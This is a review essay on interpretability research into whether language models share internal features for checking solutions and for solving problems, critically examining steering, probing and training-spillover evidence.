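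The evidence on larger models covers solving but not checking. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), four of five models settled on the sign of a simple arithmetic result in their very last layers in all 48 test cases. One of them was Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, so late calculation is not limited to very small models. But Gemma 3 27B settled late in only 22 of the 48 cases. A model that finishes a calculation early could pass the result to a check in its middle layers without outside help.

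The apple problems also involve only adding two single-digit numbers, and the models had to give a one-word verdict without writing any reasoning. This last restriction matters most, because a model that first writes "5 + 8 = 13" gets the 13 back as an ordinary token, which enters at the first layer. Written reasoning can thus do what the researchers did by hand when they moved a hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1. The explanation may therefore hold for small models that answer at once but not for any model that reasons first. Bertolazzi and colleagues suitably narrowed their claim in the abstract of the published version, where they now say that the separation seems to explain why "smaller-sized" models struggle to detect simple errors.

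### Circuits and mistakes

Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for their circuits using only solutions that the model checked correctly. The circuits may therefore also not explain why models make mistakes when checking.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined this problem in several tasks and models. Their main case is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completing sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with the right name, here Sara. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The researchers tested a well-known circuit worked out by hand and three found by automated methods. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with average values, the circuits gave the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.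 There are only two names to choose from, so the circuits gave the right name in most of the sentences the model got wrong.

Mistakes are often close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer, so we would expect circuits to reproduce them less reliably. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. This narrowed the gap in several tests on science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit on the name task. On a task about documenting computer programs, however, one automated circuit reproduced more of a small model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

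The missing errors came from parts of the model that the circuits had left out. When the researchers restored 63 combinations of attention heads and positions to the handmade circuit, the share of errors it reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The restored heads carried information that should have been irrelevant, such as what the person was giving. When the researchers replaced the object word's information with that from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

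Zhang and colleagues did not test the arithmetic circuits, so those circuits may miss much of what makes a model accept a wrong sum. But the account in *The Validation Gap* also draws on direct evidence about these mistakes. Changing the consistency heads and transferring the sum each made the models detect more of the errors they normally miss. Neither experiment shows whether the 245-edge circuit, run on its own, would accept the same repeated errors as the full model and reject the few that the model rejects.

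### Checking as a step in solving

In the apple problems, checking is a separate task, done on a solution somebody else has written, whereas a reasoning model checks its own work as it goes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using CountDown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the target and for using the right format. After training, the model always tried one combination after another and noted whether each one worked. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it marked each failure with "(not 28)" until it reached 40 * 14 / 20 and wrote "(this works)".

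This regularity told the researchers exactly where to look. They trained probes on the hidden state just before the model wrote "this" or "not", and the probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. They then used the probes to find the parts of the feed-forward steps that push the model towards one verdict or the other. The output of a feed-forward step is a weighted sum:

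output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are fixed after training, while the weights m depend on the current hidden state. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's direction for a solved problem and the 50 most similar to its direction for an unsolved one. They call the first group valid vectors and the second group invalid vectors. Many have a readable meaning. For example, one valid vector makes words such as "correctly" more likely, and one invalid vector does the same for a Chinese word for "failed".

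Turning off the valid vectors made the model less sure of its verdict, but it usually still recognised a correct attempt. Turning off the invalid vectors as well impaired this recognition more, which is surprising because those vectors should push the model towards rejecting the solution. The researchers explain that an inactive vector in this model gets a slightly negative weight rather than zero. A small negative multiple of a vector for "wrong" points towards "right", so the inactive invalid vectors were helping the model accept its solution.

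The comparison happens earlier, in attention heads. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model had reached that number. Lee and colleagues call these previous-token heads, because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Nearly all are in layers 1 to 22 of 36. The researchers switched them off in 300 games in which the model had found and recognised a solution. In nearly every case, the model then marked the correct attempt as a failure and kept searching. Switching off just three heads in layer 17 had the same effect and left most of the valid vectors almost inactive. Switching off other sets of 6 to 17 heads also disabled the check. The three heads are therefore an important part of the check, but they aren't the only set that can disable it, and the researchers don't claim to have found the full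 circuit.

Without these heads, the model could still calculate and reach the target, but it no longer identified the result as the target. In CountDown, as in the apple problems, attention heads compare two numbers in the text while other parts of the model do the arithmetic. In both cases, the check can therefore miss arithmetic errors. In one game that the researchers reproduce, the numbers were 3, 87 and 38 and the target was 46. The model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is 46, but miscalculated it as 113 and marked it "(not 46)". The check compared 113 with the target but did not detect the miscalculation.

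Unlike in the apple problems, solving here depends on the check. A model that never recognises a correct attempt never submits it, so anything that disables the heads should damage both activities. This comes close to the third sense of sharing, joint control, but in a limited way. The comparison determines when the model stops, but there is no sign that it helps the model calculate or choose a promising combination, and Lee and colleagues measured only whether the model recognised its solutions.

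Part of the checking mechanism existed before the training. When Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples of the game, switching off the previous-token heads disrupted its checking almost every time, although the checking sometimes recovered later. The three heads from layer 17 had less effect in this model. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

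The check was harder to disable in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger, general reasoning model. The researchers had to lower their threshold to 5% of attention, which selected 552 of 1,920 heads, and the smaller set they found still contained 351. Even with heads switched off, the model usually marked a correct attempt as a failure but then wrote "Wait" and accepted the solution. It may have a second way of checking, or it may simply reread what it has written. With so many heads switched off, it is also hard to tell a loss of checking from more general damage.

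In CountDown, unlike most problems, the prompt contains the number to check against. Lee and colleagues distinguish this kind of check from those that rely on general knowledge, for which they have not located the components. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) comes closer to ordinary reasoning. It uses a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and tests gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which solve about 95% of these puzzles. When the researchers corrected mistaken checks in the models' reasoning, or corrupted correct ones, the accuracy of the final solutions changed. They also traced checking to a small number of experts, which are feed-forward blocks, only some of which are active for any given token. Combining the outputs of these experts could make a model start checking. This extends the CountDown result to much larger models, where the components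 behind a check can also be few and specialised, and the quality of the solution can still depend on them.

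## Does strengthening the signal improve both checking and solving?

Researchers can test whether one feature controls both checking and solving by steering a model with the same vector while it does each. Short of training, this is the most direct test because it shows how a single intervention affects both abilities. Most earlier interventions were tested on only one. Yuan and colleagues steered a model and measured its solving, while Bertolazzi and colleagues altered consistency heads and measured checking.

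Gains in performance are better evidence than losses, because losses can come from general damage to the model. Gains in finding errors can still mislead, since a model that rejects more solutions will catch more errors even if it is no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### A mistake planted in the reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, come closest to running this test. They studied four reasoning models: Qwen3-4B and three R1-Distill models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models rarely make a mistake and then correct it, so the researchers planted mistakes. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), GPT-5 wrote the start of a chain of thought, ending in a calculation error, and the model being studied had to continue from there.

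One problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded in its chain of thought that Janet earns $20. It then wrote the solution out again as its final answer with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without ever mentioning a mistake.

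On GSM8K, the R1-Distill models recovered silently in this way in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the chain of thought in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the chain of thought (43%) than recovered silently (20%).

Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally, but the egg problem allows a simpler explanation. In its final answer, the model adds 3 and 4 again, which it can do reliably. It could therefore solve the problem, reaching $18, without checking the earlier sum or detecting that it was wrong.

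The researchers ran several variants to rule out such explanations. Silent recovery remained common on rewritten problems with new names and numbers (49% to 72%), so the models had not just memorised published answers. Hiding the question lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's rate only from 74% to 67%, which suggests it was not starting again from the question. But the chain of thought still contained the 3, the 4 and the 16, so the model could redo the sum from those. When the researchers ended the chain of thought right after the planted mistake, the four models still recovered in 67% to 81% of cases, but in that variant the model has to do most of the problem in its final answer anyway.

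The models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. On ordinary GSM8K problems, only 5% to 11% of wrong chains of thought led to a correct final answer. Recalculation would also explain this, because a model that redoes a step it got wrong will probably get it wrong again.

### The critique vector

To find a direction for this behaviour, Phan and colleagues used 1,000 GSM8K training questions and compared two runs on each. The plain run had a correct chain of thought and a correct final answer. The planted run had a wrong chain of thought but still a correct final answer. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the final answer in each run, then averaged the differences over the N questions:

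v = (1/N) × Σ (h_planted − h_plain)

They call v the critique vector. Since both runs end in a right answer, v should not simply reflect whether the final answer is right. They steered the models with v at one layer, at strengths between −1 and 1. They picked the layer where adding and subtracting v made the most difference to accuracy on training problems with planted mistakes.

The researchers also converted v into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, the same way the model scores possible next tokens from its last hidden state. For Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring words included "wrongly" and "Nope". For the 32-billion-parameter model, they included "Wait" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually". These words are consistent with the model having found an error, but they could also appear in any text that contradicts what came before.

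### One vector, two outcomes

ProcessBench tests checking with solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. With the vector added at full strength, the models found the error in about 5 percentage points more of the faulty solutions. Accuracy over all solutions, including the correct ones, rose by only 1.8 to 2.5 points. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the models reporting errors more readily, and Qwen3-4B did report errors in more of the correct solutions.

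On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers other kinds of reasoning as well as arithmetic, overall accuracy rose by 1.3 to 7.3 points. Subtracting the critique vector lowered accuracy for every model on both benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers also steered with the model's embedding of the word "wrong", which changed accuracy by up to 5 points but in no consistent direction. The best evidence that the critique vector affects checking is therefore that it had the expected effect in all 16 comparisons, rather than the size of any one gain. The researchers do not report whether the two vectors had the same length, which would make the comparison fairer.

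The second outcome is solving. On GSM8K problems with planted mistakes, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. These effects are large, but the task only partly tests solving, because each problem starts with a mistake the model didn't make and much of the difficulty is in not being misled by it. The researchers also used problems of this kind to derive the vector and choose the layer.

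Unaltered problems are a cleaner test. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers added the vector at full strength.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | +6.7 | +5.2 | −0.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +3.3 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +3.3 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

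Of these 16 results, seven are gains, seven are ties and two are losses, although Phan and colleagues describe them as consistent gains across all four models. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the three AIME gains total four problems. Phan and colleagues also sampled the models' answers randomly with a single seed, so a run with another seed could easily differ by a problem or two.

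The only sizeable gain on a large dataset is Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K. The same model scored 96% on GSM8K in another of the paper's experiments, so something in the set-up evidently differed, and the vector may have helped with that instead of with the mathematics.

The contrast between checking and solving is clearest in the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the vector improved its checking by 2.5 points on ProcessBench and 7.3 on BIG-Bench Mistake, but did not change its solving accuracy on any of the four problem sets. A vector that acted only on checking would produce this pattern.

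Subtracting the vector had a more consistent effect on solving. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 16 cases, by as much as 10 points on AIME, and rose in only one. Solving may depend on something the vector represents, or subtracting it may have impaired performance in general. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such control.

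Phan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the modest gains. The vector comes from simple arithmetic, whereas errors on AIME often reflect missing knowledge. They also add the vector at every step, whether or not anything is wrong, which can make a model revise correct work. Both reasons are consistent with the vector making a model recheck its work. Rechecking would help when the model makes a mistake on a step it can do correctly, but not when it lacks the idea it needs. Checking would then be a step in solving, as it was in the CountDown game, without sharing features with the calculation itself.

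### Error detection or a spoiled chain of thought?

The vector could reflect differences between the planted and plain runs other than recovery. In the planted runs, GPT-5 wrote the opening, the chain of thought contains a false sum, and the final answer contradicts it. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of run apart reached AUROCs of at least 0.996 at the best layers. On GSM8K it worked well from almost the first layer, where hidden states still mostly reflect the words.

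Phan and colleagues respond to this concern in an appendix by applying the probe to runs that had both a planted mistake and a wrong final answer. A probe that detected only spoiled chains of thought would classify all of these runs as recovered, and one that detected only recovery would classify none as recovered. The probe classified 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with about 99% or more of the runs that really had recovered.

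They describe 64% to 68% as close to the 50% that a random classifier would score, and conclude that the probe detects recovery. But the relevant comparison is with a figure near zero, because the probe correctly classifies nearly all the plain runs as not recovered. It misclassifies about two-thirds of the failures as recoveries, so much of what it detects must be the spoiled chain of thought. When the question is hidden, the figure falls to 46% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 34% for the largest, which is better evidence that the probe detects recovery.

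The researchers also trained a new probe to separate recovered runs from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500. Both groups contain planted mistakes, so the probe must be using some other difference between them, but that difference need not be that the model detected the error. The probe reads the final answer, which is right in recovered runs and wrong in failed ones, so it could be detecting whether the answer repeats the numbers in the chain of thought. The two groups also contain different questions, and the failed runs may be on harder ones.

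The new probe also does not validate the critique vector, which still comes from comparing planted and plain runs. A better vector would be the difference between recovered and failed runs, ideally on the same question. If steering with that vector improved both ProcessBench scores and ordinary problem-solving, the case for a shared feature would be much stronger.

### Signals that predict errors but do not fix them

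Other researchers have tried to use error signals to correct a model's output, mostly with less success. Several used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features because many correspond to something recognisable in the text.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to program correctness in Gemma-2-2b's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. To predict errors, they chose the feature whose average strength differed most between tasks the model failed and tasks it passed. To steer the model, they chose the feature that differed most in how often it was active. These were different features, one in layer 19 and the other in layer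 16.

Steering with the second feature fixed 4.04% of the programs that had failed but broke 14.66% of those that had worked. The model originally solved 29.9% of the tasks, so steering would fix about 28 programs and break about 44 for every 1,000 tasks.

Tahimic and Cheng take this as a sign that the model has separate mechanisms for detecting and correcting errors. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they selected the features by different rules and did not steer with the one that predicts errors. That feature is also a weak predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They call it reliable because its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.821. But about 70% of the programs failed, so flagging every program would score just as well.

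The steering feature may not represent correctness either. Removing its direction from the model's weights broke 84% of the working programs, compared with 19% for a control feature, and the model tended to write comments or nothing. Removing a feature that the model needs to write any code, correct or not, would have the same effect.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between detection and correction. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a medical hazard, and asked it what to do. A probe on the hidden states distinguished hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's replies recommended urgent action for only 45.1% of the hazards. The researchers conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge but fails to act on it.

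The two percentages measure different things, and flaws in both measurements make the gap look larger than it is. The program that scored the replies looked for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to the care coordinator. With a better list of phrases, the detection rate rose to 72.9%. The probe already reached 96% at the first layer, so most of its success requires little processing by the model. It may partly detect whether a message came from a physician or a real patient. A physician wrote half of the messages, and 132 of those 200 described hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of (132/144 + 188/256)/2, or about 83%.

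Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the 79 hazards that the model had missed. They subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scaled the result to length 1 and steered with it. At strength 1, this fixed 5 misses and broke 5 of the 65 correct detections, which was no better than steering with a random direction. At strength 10, it fixed 19 and broke 4. Steering with 20 sparse-autoencoder features, chosen from 3,695 that were associated with hazards, changed no verdicts.

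The model did better on the hazards with steering at strength 10, but the researchers report no corresponding result for the 256 harmless messages. The direction points from silence towards alarm, so steering may just have made the model raise the alarm more often. The ProcessBench results are ambiguous in the same way.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) audited features more thoroughly, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers using features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then screened out features that depended strongly on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's format, the order of the options or the topic. They changed 55 of the remaining features one at a time, by setting each to zero, setting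 it to its average or raising it.

The interventions shifted the model's preference between answers but rarely changed its choice. Of 41,280 interventions on the question or the options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. Intervening on the selected features corrected wrong answers more often than intervening on random features (0.19% against 0.06%), so the selected features have some influence. But the same intervention could push the model towards the right answer with one prompt format and away from it with another, which should not happen if the feature represents correctness.

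The audit also covered an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for selecting features that predict errors. Its features moved the model's preferences about ten times as far, but there was no clear evidence that they corrected more answers. Of its 711 features, 95.5% failed the screen in every setting where the method used them. A high failure rate is partly expected, because the screen rejects any feature that ranks in the top fifth of features on even one of four tests. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of all features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail in any given setting.

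Changing one feature at a time may also be too weak a test, since a signal spread over many features would barely change. None of these experiments had the model both solve problems and check solutions, so they can't show whether solving and checking share a feature.

### What a solving direction looks like

Some directions do improve solving a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes how to construct one for a single question. The model first writes a chain of thought. The researchers then copy the hidden state at each of its tokens, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer alone. If the model now answers correctly, they label the copied state as recovering, and otherwise as failed. The direction combines the averages of the two groups:

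d = average of recovering states − 0.5 × average of failed states

Finally, they rotate the hidden state at the end of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length. The table gives the average accuracy over 25 reasoning tasks.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
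| Direct answer, rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, the model wrote about 19 tokens per answer, compared with roughly 200 or more for a chain of thought. It answered simple questions almost at once and wrote out brief steps for arithmetic problems.

The researchers needed the correct answer to label the states, so these gains do not mean that the model could have found the answers on its own. They also had around 200 states to try for each question. On a yes-or-no question, many of those would produce the right answer by luck, and a direction made from them might represent little more than "yes". Luck is a less likely explanation in arithmetic, where a state has to lead to a particular number. The states that recover the correct answer there may carry an intermediate result or the next step from the chain of thought.

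The last row of the table, which gives the result of averaging the directions for a task, matters most for the question of a shared signal. Averaging should cancel what is specific to each question and keep what the directions have in common, such as a general signal for being on the right track. Pushing the model in the average direction did not help it solve problems, even on the questions used to compute the average. Yet the same study's probes could distinguish recovering from failed states on other tasks, usually better than chance, so the states have something in common that a probe can detect.

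Each direction that greatly improves solving thus seems to carry information about one particular question. The critique vector is the same for every question, so it can make a model more likely to recheck its work but can't supply the missing step. Training a model to check or write critiques doesn't have this limitation, because it changes the weights, which produce different hidden states for each problem.

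## When would shared features make training in checking improve solving?

Whether training in checking improves solving depends on which weights it changes and in which direction. For a single small training step, a short calculation shows whether solving improves.

### One training step

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are bad. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. Let g_check and g_solve be the gradients of the checking loss and the solving loss, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one step on checking,

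change in solving loss ≈ −η × (g_solve · g_check)

A training step on checking moves each weight by −η times its checking gradient, which changes the solving loss by approximately that movement times the weight's solving gradient. Adding these changes over all the weights gives −η times the dot product of the two gradients, so the step improves solving if the dot product is positive and makes it worse if the dot product is negative. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the same approximation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* to calculate how training on one answer changes a model's score for another.

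A weight that matters only to checking or only to solving adds nothing to the dot product. A single training step on checking can therefore improve solving only if the two share weights, but sharing weights is not enough, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Even a positive dot product doesn't prove that the model has a shared correctness signal, since both activities might benefit from a better grasp of algebraic notation.

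The formula is exact only for very small steps of plain gradient descent. Adam, the training method that Razin and colleagues and many others use, rescales each weight's step, which can change the size of the effect and even its sign. The gradients also change over thousands of steps, so a dot product measured at the start may not predict the effect of the full training run.

### A toy model

The following model is an illustration and much simpler than any real network. It has one internal feature, z, which it calculates from an input vector x with weights u. The feature feeds two scores:

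z = u·x  checking score = a × z  solving score = b × z

A higher checking score makes the model more likely to accept the answer it is reading, and a higher solving score makes it more likely to produce the right answer itself. At the start, z = 1, a = 1, b = 0.5, and x has length 1. The model reads a right answer, so training should raise the checking score. The learning rate is 0.1 and the error signal is 0.4, meaning the checking loss falls by 0.4 per unit increase in the checking score.

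One training step has these effects:

- The weight a rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × z = 0.04, to 1.04.
- The weights u move by 0.1 × 0.4 × a = 0.04 in the direction of x, so z also rises to 1.04.
- The weight b stays at 0.5, because checking does not use it.

The checking score rises from 1 to 1.04 × 1.04, or about 1.08. Half of the gain comes through u and half through a. The solving score rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.04 = 0.52, although the model has had no training in solving.

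The solving score would not change if b were 0, or if the researcher trained only a and kept u fixed. If b were −0.5, the solving score would fall by 0.02, so training in checking can also make solving worse through a shared feature.

The example favors spillover by using the same x for both activities. A real model has a finished answer in its input when it checks but not when it solves, so its hidden states differ. If the input during solving is another vector x′ of length 1, the solving score rises by 0.02 × (x·x′). With a dot product of 0.25, the rise is 0.005.

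The example also treats a higher solving score as better solving. A real model chooses between many possible answers, and it chooses better only if the right answer's score rises more than the wrong answers' scores. A feature that means "this question is easy" might raise all the scores equally, and the model would make the same choice as before.

### Three ways to learn to check

Training can improve the toy model's checking in three ways. It can change a, which gives a new readout of a feature the model already has. It can change u, which sharpens the shared feature. Or it can build a separate circuit, here a second feature that feeds only the checking score. Suppose that this second feature starts with the same values as z and that training changes only one part of the model at a time.

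| What training changes | Checking score | Solving score |
|---|---|---|
| The readout, a | +0.04 | 0 |
| The shared feature, through u | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| A separate circuit for checking | +0.04 | 0 |

Checking improves by the same amount in all three cases, but solving improves only when the shared feature becomes sharper. We therefore can't tell from better verdicts alone how the model learned to give them. In the first row, checking and solving both use z, but training the readout leaves solving unchanged, so a shared feature is not enough for training in checking to improve solving.

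A new readout could account for a lot of the improvement in checking in real models. The hidden states behind gpt-oss-20b's verdicts on its own programs predicted correctness better than the verdicts did. Training might close part of that gap without changing anything the model uses to write programs.

Razin and colleagues analyse a pure case of this. They keep the hidden states fixed and train only a linear scorer on top of them, using pairs of a right and a wrong answer. After a step on one pair, the score of a new answer changes by

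η × g × h_new · (h_right − h_wrong)

Here h is the hidden state at the end of each answer, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is small if the scorer already ranks the pair correctly. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the right answer's than to the wrong answer's. Such a scorer can learn to judge answers it has never seen, including answers in different words, without changing how the underlying model solves problems.

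Training in checking could improve solving by making a shared feature track correctness more closely. Suppose a feature z partly reflects whether a calculation is right and partly how long the answer is. Training in checking could make z depend less on length, which would also help a solver that relies on z.

The consistency heads in small arithmetic models may be a separate circuit. Training could make these heads better at comparing two numbers in the text without improving the later layers that do the addition.

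Researchers could find out what changed inside the model by training new probes after it has learned to check. If only the readout has changed, the new probes will do no better than the old ones. If the model has formed a separate circuit for checking, they will do better on hidden states from checking but not on those from solving. If a shared feature has become sharper, they should do better on both. Researchers could also train only the last layer, which rules out any change to earlier features.

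Written reasoning, which the toy model leaves out, gives checking another way to affect solving. For example, the model trained on the CountDown game stops searching when its check succeeds. In a model like this, the verdict becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so a better check could improve solving even if the check has its own circuit. A gain in solving after training in checking would then reflect better use of the check, with no change in how the model calculates.

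### A perfect checker that can't solve

Some researchers have suggested that certain models are poor checkers because training forces them to learn solving at the same time. Razin and colleagues proved that it need not. Their theorem concerns implicit reward models, which have no separate output for verdicts. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it:

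score = β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The constant β sets the scale. This looks like the case where spillover should be hardest to avoid, because the model uses the same probabilities to score answers and to write them. Yet Razin and colleagues show that such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin of at least δ, while

new chance of writing a right answer ≤ e^(δ/β) × old chance

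The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the old probabilities of all right answers by e^(δ/β), leaving those of wrong answers unchanged, and dividing everything by the new total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The division shifts all the scores by the same amount, so right answers still score exactly δ higher than wrong ones. The total is greater than 1, so the probability of each right answer grows by a factor of less than e^(δ/β).

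Suppose this factor is 10 and the model originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem. After becoming a perfect checker, it has at most a one-in-100-million chance. Razin and colleagues also state that if the original model's chance of success shrinks so fast with problem length that repeated sampling becomes impractical, the same can be true of the perfect checker.

The result is different for problems the model can sometimes solve. If it starts with a 20% chance of success, the same construction gives right answers a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and wrong answers a weight of 0.8. The new chance of success is 2/2.8, or 71%. An implicit reward model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one must have become a better solver if it had some initial chance of success. Training has multiplied the probability of every right answer by a larger factor than that of any wrong answer.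 Since the probabilities still add up to 1, the combined probability of the right answers must rise. The theorem therefore allows spillover to be negligible on very hard problems but doesn't show that it is absent.

The theorem shows that a suitable set of probabilities exists, but not that training will find it or that a network of a given size can represent it. Constructing it requires knowing which answers are right. The bound weakens quickly as the margin grows relative to β, though a tiny margin is enough to rank answers correctly. With β = 0.01, as in the experiments, a margin of 1 would give a factor of e^100, which is too large to rule anything out.

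Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy because it only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link, but no known method finds such a route quickly in every large network. The researchers generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points, and paired each network with one correct route and one incorrect one. They trained all the weights of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, in two forms.

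| | Linear scorer on the hidden state | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Right route scored higher, training networks | 100% | 100% |
| Right route scored higher, test networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes written | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward model learned to check almost perfectly but never produced a correct route. Changing the learning rate, β or the size of the networks gave similar results.

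The score of zero does not rule out a small gain in solving, because the experiment was too small to detect one. The model wrote one route per network, for a total of 3,600 attempts over three training runs. Ten points can form 181,440 different loops, so if a network has only one correct loop, a random guess has a 1 in 181,440 chance of finding it. A model ten times better than chance would still most likely have scored zero. The experiment does show that a model can become excellent at checking while remaining useless at solving.

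The checking task may also have been easier than it sounds. The networks linked about 38% of all pairs of points on average. If the wrong routes were random orderings, only about four of their ten steps would follow a link, compared with all ten in a correct route. A model could tell them apart by roughly counting the steps that follow links, which would help little in finding a route.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how narrowly an implicit reward model can learn. The researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer replies that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over replies that disagree. The models ranked these replies perfectly, but when the researchers reworded them ("My response would be absolutely"), accuracy fell to about 2%. Linear scorers on the same models' hidden states stayed at 100%. So even when a model uses the same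 probabilities to score and write, training may change how likely it is to use particular words without carrying over to other answers with the same meaning.

### One memory with two thresholds

The Hamiltonian task is designed to make checking much easier than solving. Checking and solving seem closer for facts, since a model needs the same information to state a fact and to confirm it. Davidson and colleagues traced both abilities to the same training data. They taught models 150 invented facts, using ten differently worded sentences for each. The training contained only plain statements, with no questions or verdicts, so any skill at solving or checking had to come from those statements.

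Solving lagged behind checking in all eight models but usually caught up with more training. It never fully caught up in the smaller Phi-4 model, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when either ability emerged. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, solving collapsed, while checking declined more slowly and levelled off well above it.

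A single memory shared by checking and solving can explain these findings. Suppose each possible answer has a memory strength. When checking, the model accepts any answer with a strength above 1, and when solving, it states the strongest answer if that answer's strength is above 3. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Stage | Memory strength | Checking | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2 | accepts the fact | fails |
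| Late in training | 4 | accepts the fact | states the fact |
| After training on other facts | 2 | accepts the fact | fails |
| After an update to the fact | old 2, new 4 | accepts both versions | states the new version |

The last row matches the finding that updated models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Two separate memories, one for solving and one for checking, could produce the same pattern, but a gap between the two activities is not evidence against a shared feature.

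Researchers could also miss spillover because of the thresholds. If training in checking raises a shared memory's strength from 0.5 to 2, the model's verdict becomes right but it still can't state the fact, so its accuracy at solving stays at zero. The probability that the model gives to the right answer would be a more sensitive measure, since it could rise long before the answer becomes the model's first choice.

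Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in much larger commercial models, using how much has been written about a fact as a rough guide to how often it appears in training data. For professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time, and rejected a false one 88% of the time. For winning lottery numbers, which receive little lasting coverage, solving didn't catch up with checking in any year. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve solving, which makes sense because a model can't work out a basketball score or lottery number that it doesn't remember.

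### Checking by solving again

In mathematics, a checker can solve the problem itself and compare answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how much checking depends on the checker's own ability to solve. They had 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o solve problems and judge the solutions of all 15 models. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about text. The researchers measured solving ability as the share of correct answers over 64 attempts per problem. Checkers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their performance was measured by balanced accuracy.

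Over all problems, better solvers were better checkers, and the relationship was close to a straight line in mathematics and knowledge. It changed with the difficulty of the problem:

- On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and checking was above 0.9.
- On easy problems, checking improved steadily with solving ability and then rose sharply among the strongest solvers.
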